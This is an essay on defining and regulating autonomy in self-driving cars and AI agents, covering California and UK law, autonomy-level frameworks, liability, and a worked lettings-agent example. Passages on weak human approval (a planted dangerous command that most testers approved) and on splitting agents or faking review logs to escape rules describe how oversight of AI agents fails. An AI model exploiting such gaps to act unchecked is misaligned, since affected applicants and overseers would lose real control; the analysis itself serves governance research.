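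The level 2 classification still matters a great deal to Tesla. Under California's April 2026 rules, a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy its autonomous vehicles commercially. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum for each testing phase as 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. Early in 2026, CBT News reported that Tesla had documented 562 autonomous test miles in California since 2016, and none since 2019. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) reports that permit holders together drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

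Tesla's customers were driving with its software every day, but this didn't add to that total because a level 2 car doesn't need a testing permit. Even the "robotaxi" service Tesla started in the San Francisco Bay Area in July 2025 used human drivers. Aaj TV's *Tesla touts California robotaxis but does nothing to get permits* describes it as a chauffeur service.

By August 2026 some Tesla owners were using Full Self-Driving for 95 percent of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), but the software was still at level 2 and the owners were still responsible for the car. Both are defensible while the software makes mistakes that a driver has to catch. But as mistakes become rarer, drivers have less reason to pay attention, and the level doesn't change until the manufacturer or a regulator decides that they no longer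 have to.

California's new wording could force that decision earlier. Tesla has publicly said that its goal is unsupervised driving. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company now plans to offer this in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, if they join its robotaxi fleet. The DMV could argue that the present software is "designed with the goal" of reaching level 4. Tesla could answer that the statute excludes driver assistance that a person must still monitor. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department need not accept a manufacturer's own classification, since it may also use demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage.

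### Britain's single test

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government applies a single test instead of a ladder of levels. A vehicle passes if its makers intend it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". This threshold is close to the line between SAE levels 2 and 3, but a manufacturer can't cross it just by changing the driver's instructions. The government must authorise the vehicle under safety principles meant to make it at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

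Authorisation also changes who is liable. While an authorised system is driving, the "user-in-charge" in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives, though they still have duties such as insuring it. The company behind the system is responsible to the regulator for how it drives. If the car signals the user to take over, the user becomes responsible again after a transition period. Under a separate 2018 act, the insurer compensates crash victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

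A manufacturer could leave liability with drivers by never applying for authorisation. But the 2024 Act makes it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way likely to make people think it can drive unmonitored, so the manufacturer would lose its best selling point. The government said in 2025 that it planned to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

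### Ladders for AI agents

Researchers have proposed similar ladders for AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. The table applies these levels to the bookkeeper's invoices.

| Level | User's role | How the invoices get paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The bookkeeper plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
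| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the bookkeeper can take over any part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and regularly asks for advice |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs approval for an important step |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the bookkeeper can only read the log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. To show this, they describe how a single research agent, with the same model, tools and task, would work at each level. At level 1 it suggests search terms while the user writes a report, and at level 5 it delivers the finished report.

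They propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent can operate. A developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent new tools or moving it to a new environment. To find the level, an evaluator would first run the agent without help. If the agent completed enough of its tasks, it would be at level 5. If not, the evaluator would add approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeded.

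This procedure makes the autonomy level depend on capability again. An agent that pays the wrong suppliers all night and never asks for help would fail the first round, and might end up at level 3 because it needed advice to succeed. It would then rank below a competent agent, even though its owner leaves both alone. A certificate meant for safety would have to record what the agent does when nobody answers, regardless of how well it performs.

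Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), also grade autonomy from none to full, but they define it as a system's capacity to act without outside direction. They grade three other properties separately: how much the system can affect its environment, how complex its goals are, and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. Each system therefore gets a profile instead of a single rank. This allows them to describe the research agent and the payment agent without ranking one above the other, but a legislature that wanted to treat one more strictly would still have to decide how much weight to give each property.

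### Liability by level

*Levels of Autonomy* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2024) suggested using a scale of autonomy to decide who pays when an agent causes harm. A later version, Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), sets out five levels based on the range of an agent's tasks, its access to outside tools, and whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts. Users would bear most of the liability at the lower levels, and developers would bear more at the higher ones. Level 5 agents might justify strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care.

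The argument is that liability should follow control, because the party in control is best placed to prevent the harm. This rule would also give developers a reason to build in approval steps and spending limits, which could keep an agent at level 3 or 4. Interface takes the British Act as its model and describes it as based on levels, although it has a single test. The difference matters because British users give up control only to a government-authorised system. Interface acknowledges that AI agents have no comparable authorisation, so users need to take more care in choosing an agent.

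Responsibility in the middle of the scale is also unclear. Interface says in its summary that responsibility starts to shift towards developers at level 3, but its detailed discussion assigns level 3 responsibility to users. A court would have to settle this before it could decide who pays for a level 3 agent's mistake.

### When one click changes the level

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent has a setting called "ask before each payment". With the setting on, the agent is at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. The bookkeeper then turns the setting off, and the agent pays invoices all weekend without asking. It is now at level 5, or very close to it, although its developer has changed nothing.

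If the legal level depends on the current setting, a certificate issued on Thursday is wrong by Saturday. Liability also shifts strangely, because on a simple reading of Interface's scale, the bookkeeper who gives up control by turning off the safeguard passes some of the liability for the weekend's mistakes to the developer. Interface acknowledges this danger and says that neither party should escape responsibility entirely.

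If the level depends on the highest available setting, the certificate stays accurate, but customers who never turn off approvals have to use a product with level 5 duties. The Geneva description of autonomous weapons, which also depends on capability, has the same drawback. For agents, the highest-setting rule is probably better, since the developer can avoid the heavier duties by removing the setting or by capping what the agent can spend while approvals are off. A court could then hold the bookkeeper responsible for turning approvals off, and the developer for what the agent was able to do afterwards. This would require a record of who changed the setting and when.

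The gap between levels 4 and 5 may also be small in practice. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to complete a dangerous task is about as risky as one that needs none. They also worry that users will approve actions without reading them.

### The case against levels

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the department stop using levels of autonomy. It argued that levels direct attention to the machine rather than to how people and machines divide the work. That division differs between tasks and changes during a mission. A drone may take off and hold its course by itself while a pilot decides where it goes and whether it fires, so no single level describes its autonomy. The board wanted designers to specify instead which tasks people and machines do in each phase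 of a mission.

The same is true of an office agent that, in one morning, reads email unwatched (level 5), asks for advice on disputed invoices (level 3) and needs approval to pay (level 4). A law that used the highest level would regulate the agent based on its email reading, and a law that used an average would obscure how much autonomy it has over payments.

Defenders of ladders can reply that graded duties give companies less reason to stay just below any one threshold. If all of a law's duties start at one threshold and cost €100,000 a year, a company saves the full €100,000 by staying just below it. If the law spreads the same duties evenly over four steps, moving down one step saves only €25,000 a year.

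This argument is good only if the duties are actually spread out. In California, levels 3, 4 and 5 all require a permit and level 2 does not, so a manufacturer still gains a great deal by staying at level 2. Smaller steps don't remove the incentive either, since a company will change a setting for €25,000 if the change costs nothing. Grading the duties also doesn't answer the board's objection that one system can operate at several levels at once. A legislature could meet that objection by setting a level for each of the agent's powers, so that the agent might read email at level 5 but make payments only at level 4.

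## The tests applied to one AI agent

Suppose a letting company uses an AI agent to fill its flats. The agent reads rental applications, orders credit checks, ranks the applicants and sends offers and refusals. Its supplier advertises it as a replacement for letting staff. It runs on a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train.

The agent has three settings. Under single approval, an employee reads each file and approves every action before the agent takes it. Under batch approval, the employee receives 200 finished decisions, spends 20 minutes on them, or six seconds each, and changes one. Under flagged review, the agent sends most letters by itself and shows the employee only the cases it flags as doubtful, say 10 in every 200.

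### Eight scope clauses

The table gives one sentence about AI agents for each kind of test from the earlier sections. The ladder in the last row comes from IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the current version of the Singapore government's voluntary advice. At step 1, a person approves every action. At step 2, the person works alongside the agent and approves significant actions. At step 3, the person approves only critical actions or deals with failures, and at step 4 the person only observes.

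| Test | "This law applies to any AI agent…" | Single approval | Batch approval | Flagged review | Cheapest way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | "whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Switch to a small model trained on a large one's answers |
| Design purpose | "that its supplier designed to decide who gets a tenancy." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Advertise it as a tool that helps staff decide |
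| Capability | "that is capable of accepting or refusing applicants without human intervention." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Remove its power to send letters and have a clerk send them |
| Actual operation | "while it accepts or refuses applicants without human intervention." | No | No | Yes, for unflagged cases | Approve everything in batches |
| Solely automated | "that decides on tenancies with no meaningful human involvement." | No | Yes | Yes, for unflagged cases | Record a longer review of each file |
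| Substantially replace | "whose ranking outweighs every other factor in the decision." | Depends on how staff use the ranking | Yes | Yes, for unflagged cases | Adopt a policy that gives the ranking 49 percent of the weight |
| Wide definition | "that has any degree of autonomy and infers how to produce its output." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Replace the model with rules that people wrote |
| Ladder | "that operates at step 3 or 4." | No | No | Yes | Approve everything in batches |

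The company's settings don't affect whether four of the clauses apply. The compute clause depends only on the model, so it would stop applying if the company switched to a smaller model, even if that model refused the same people. The purpose clause depends on what the supplier intended, and the supplier can describe that intention differently without changing the software. *Meaningful human involvement*, by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reports that many suppliers of recruitment tools did not design or market them to make hiring decisions, but employers were using them that way.

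The capability clause covers single approval because the software also contains the flagged setting. Like the Geneva definition, the clause burdens careful users too. But anyone can change the setting in seconds during a busy week, and the applicants would never know.

A test of actual operation is fairer to the careful company, but it can't work without logs. The software is identical under all three settings, so inspecting it doesn't show who approved a refusal last March. The log has to show which setting was on, who opened the file, for how long, and what they changed. The company that supplies the underlying model can't provide this information. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 actions by customers' agents, but the researchers could not reliably link those actions into whole sessions or see any review that happened later in a customer's own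 system.

### Six seconds per file

The results of the tests differ most for batch approval. Someone has approved every letter, so the clause on actual operation doesn't apply, and the agent falls on the lowest step of the ladder, which ranks it as less autonomous than under flagged review. But if the employee spent the same 20 minutes on 10 flagged files, each would get two minutes, twenty times as long as a file in the batch.

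The human involvement test deals with this better. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), uses a lettings platform as an example of a system that takes decisions about people. Under the draft, a reviewer should meet the usual conditions, such as considering the relevant data, for every decision, and no reviewer can do that for a rental application in six seconds. Occasional spot checks are not enough either, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The same reasoning applies to the 190 unflagged cases. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice.

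The ICO's recruitment report describes a closely similar case, in which a manager has every candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score, and was trained to review them all. In practice the manager reads the green files and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Candidates who got through the same process may have had a real human decision.

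Changing one decision in 200 proves little by itself. In a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected the actions of a coding agent, and researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. If the letting agent wrongly refused ten people and the employee noticed mistakes at the overall rate, the employee would catch

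10 × 0.136 ≈ 1.4

of them. One change in 200 is therefore roughly what an inattentive reviewer would produce, though the figure alone can't rule out a careful one. The comparison is loose, since the testers were reviewing code in an artificial setting, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check.

Anthropic also found that users of its coding agent reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes but only 3 percent of its requests to take an action. The letting company might therefore get its employee to think harder by having them approve the ranking criteria before the agent starts. But under the ICO's draft, designing or building a system doesn't count as involvement in the decisions it later makes, so a company whose employee approved only the criteria would probably still be taking solely automated decisions.

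### Duties tied to things an inspector can check

Several recent proposals avoid asking how autonomous an agent is. Osmond and Jego want regulators to look at its tools and permissions instead. They argue that telling a model not to do something is not a real limit, because the model may still produce the forbidden command. An access control blocks the command even then. IMDA gives companies the same advice.

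Nannini and colleagues would have the supplier start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The letting agent's inventory would be short. The agent reads an inbox, queries a credit agency, writes a ranking and sends letters, and it affects everyone who applies. A law could then attach duties to particular entries. For example, any agent allowed to send refusals might have to tell applicants how to reach a person.

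An agent's permissions can be hard to judge from its code. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could score an agent's autonomy by reading its code without running it. Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, on five attributes. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.65 on how far the code keeps a person involved, but only 0.30 on what actions the application could take. One reason is that developers can add their own tools, which complicates the review. A list of permissions is also little help in predicting what an agent will do if it can run any code it writes.

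A spending limit would suit the bookkeeper's payment agent but would do almost nothing to limit the harm from the letting agent. The letting agent spends money only on credit checks, and its worst mistakes deprive applicants of a home.

A duty tied to irreversible acts fits better, although it isn't immediately obvious which acts are irreversible. The company can withdraw a refusal an hour after sending it, but not once another applicant has signed the lease. A law could require the agent to keep refusals provisional until a person has looked at the file, or require human approval before the lease becomes binding. IMDA describes a software company, Dayos, that sorts its internal IT requests by how severe a mistake would be, whether it could be undone, and whether human review is practical. Dayos's agent handles 60 percent of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30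 percent, and doesn't handle the remaining 10 percent.

Such a duty would probably be a small burden for most agents. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions in its sample were irreversible, though a model made that estimate and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. The duty would affect the letting agent much more, because Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, and sending a letter is one of the four things this agent does for each applicant.

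Limits on running time without review are easy to state but measure the wrong thing for this agent. It might process 200 applications in a few minutes, so a one-hour limit would never apply. A faster model would also look less autonomous because it does the same work in less time. Running time also depends heavily on product settings. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that its coding agent works nine times longer between interruptions when an automatic check replaces the earlier default of asking the user. A better limit for the letting agent would be the number of refusals it can send before a person properly reviews some of them.

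Records of human changes come closest to measuring the property that matters here. In its draft, the ICO tells organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers change the agent's actions and how quickly they respond, and treats low rates and short times as warning signs. The batch reviewer shows both signs, changing 0.5 percent of the agent's actions and responding in six seconds.

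Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, make a broader proposal that could unify these duties. They argue that an organisation takes on legal duties when it chooses to let an agent act without prior review, and that it should set the limits of the agent's authority in advance. A reviewer would count only if they had the information, authority and time to stop an action before it did harm. Artzt and deVadoss want a higher standard for decisions about essential interests, such as housing.

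### Split agents, staged records and small firms

A company can avoid duties that depend on an agent's permissions by dividing those permissions among several agents. Suppose the letting company replaces its agent with three. One reads applications and checks credit, another ranks the applicants but can't send letters, and a third sends letters according to the ranking. No agent can both choose and refuse tenants by itself, so the duties don't apply if the law tests each agent separately.

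IMDA advises companies to use several agents with narrow permissions instead of one with access to everything, so a regulator can't simply treat splitting as a sign of evasion. The law would have to assess linked agents together, as the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems do. That requires knowing which agents belong together and who answers for them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh's observation that the infrastructure for identifying and registering agents is missing. One of the two models they describe ties each agent to a legally responsible human. That would work well in this example, since all three agents would lead back to the same letting company. It would be harder if three different firms each supplied and ran one of them.

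Cihon and colleagues found a related problem within single applications. A person may talk to one agent while it directs many others that nobody supervises. An inspector who only checked for a human in the loop would find that person and could miss the unsupervised agents.

Companies can also fake their records. If the regulator looks for short review times, the employee can leave each file open for two minutes while doing something else. If it looks for low rates of change, the employee can reverse a few borderline decisions every day, which would harm real applicants. Planting errors among the applications makes the results harder to fake. The company could do this itself, but a regulator would have more reason to make the errors realistic. The regulator would also need the staff to do it, and Gardhouse and colleagues already consider the level of government resourcing for the EU's AI Act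 one of the reasons the Act suits agents badly.

Real review is hardest on small firms. If reading a file properly takes five minutes, 200 files take 16 hours and 40 minutes instead of 20 minutes. A national company can hire somebody to do this, but an agency with two employees loses about one working day from each. Some work, such as learning the rules, also takes every firm the same time, however many flats it lets. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) includes the cost of this familiarisation for each organisation.

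Logging is probably a smaller burden than the hours of reading. In the pilot by Cihon and colleagues, the raters placed none of the ten applications in the category with no logs, though they had trouble judging whether the logs would mean much to an ordinary user. A law could require suppliers to include a readable record of approvals in the product, which would spread that cost over all their customers, but it couldn't spread the hours of reading in the same way.

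### Lighter duties where the review is real

A law could combine these ideas by covering every agent that could act alone and then reducing the duties of companies that prove they supervise their agents. The capability clause would apply to the letting agent under all three settings. By default, the company would have to register the agent, tell applicants about it, test its refusals for errors and bias, and offer an appeal to a person. If the company could show that someone really reviewed each decision, it would only have to stay registered and keep its records.

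Under this scheme, a company would qualify for the lighter duties with single approval but not with batch approval. With flagged review, it would owe the full duties for the 190 applicants whose files nobody read. Companies that claimed the lighter duties would remain on the register, so the regulator would know which companies to check. This would avoid the problem in New York City, where outsiders could not tell employers who had broken the hiring law from those it did not cover.

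Britain's replacement for Article 22 already resembles the combined scheme. Erskine-Fox describes it as led by safeguards in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The ICO tells employers either to involve a person meaningfully in every decision or to apply the safeguards for automated decisions. But an employer can avoid those safeguards by judging for itself that the involvement is meaningful, whereas the combined scheme would require it to show its evidence.

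The scheme would still leave it unclear how much human review counts as real. Six seconds is too short and five minutes is probably enough, but a company that spends 45 seconds on each file would still argue that it deserves the lighter duties. The answer would matter less, because the agent would be covered either way. But if the full duties were expensive, the company would have nearly as much reason as it has now to make its reviews look more thorough on paper.

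The scheme also grants lighter duties for human review that may do little good. An employee can spend five minutes reviewing each file and still accept a wrong credit report, as the experiments on automation bias suggest. Yet a company with a well-tested automatic check on its refusals would owe the full duties. Anthropic, which sells agents and has an interest in the outcome, warns that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The law could instead base the lighter duties on the measured rate at which a person or a program catches errors, but then an applicant might lose the chance to have a human consider the case.

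The capability clause causes the most serious failure. The letting company can revoke the agent's permission to send letters and have a clerk copy each offer and refusal into an email. The agent then cannot refuse anyone without human intervention, so it falls outside the law, and the company does not owe even the lighter duties. The applicants are no better off, because the clerk sends whatever the agent recommends. To cover this arrangement, the law would also need a test of influence, like the one the EU's highest court applied to credit scores in *SCHUFA*, and somebody would again have to judge how heavily the clerk relies on the ranking.
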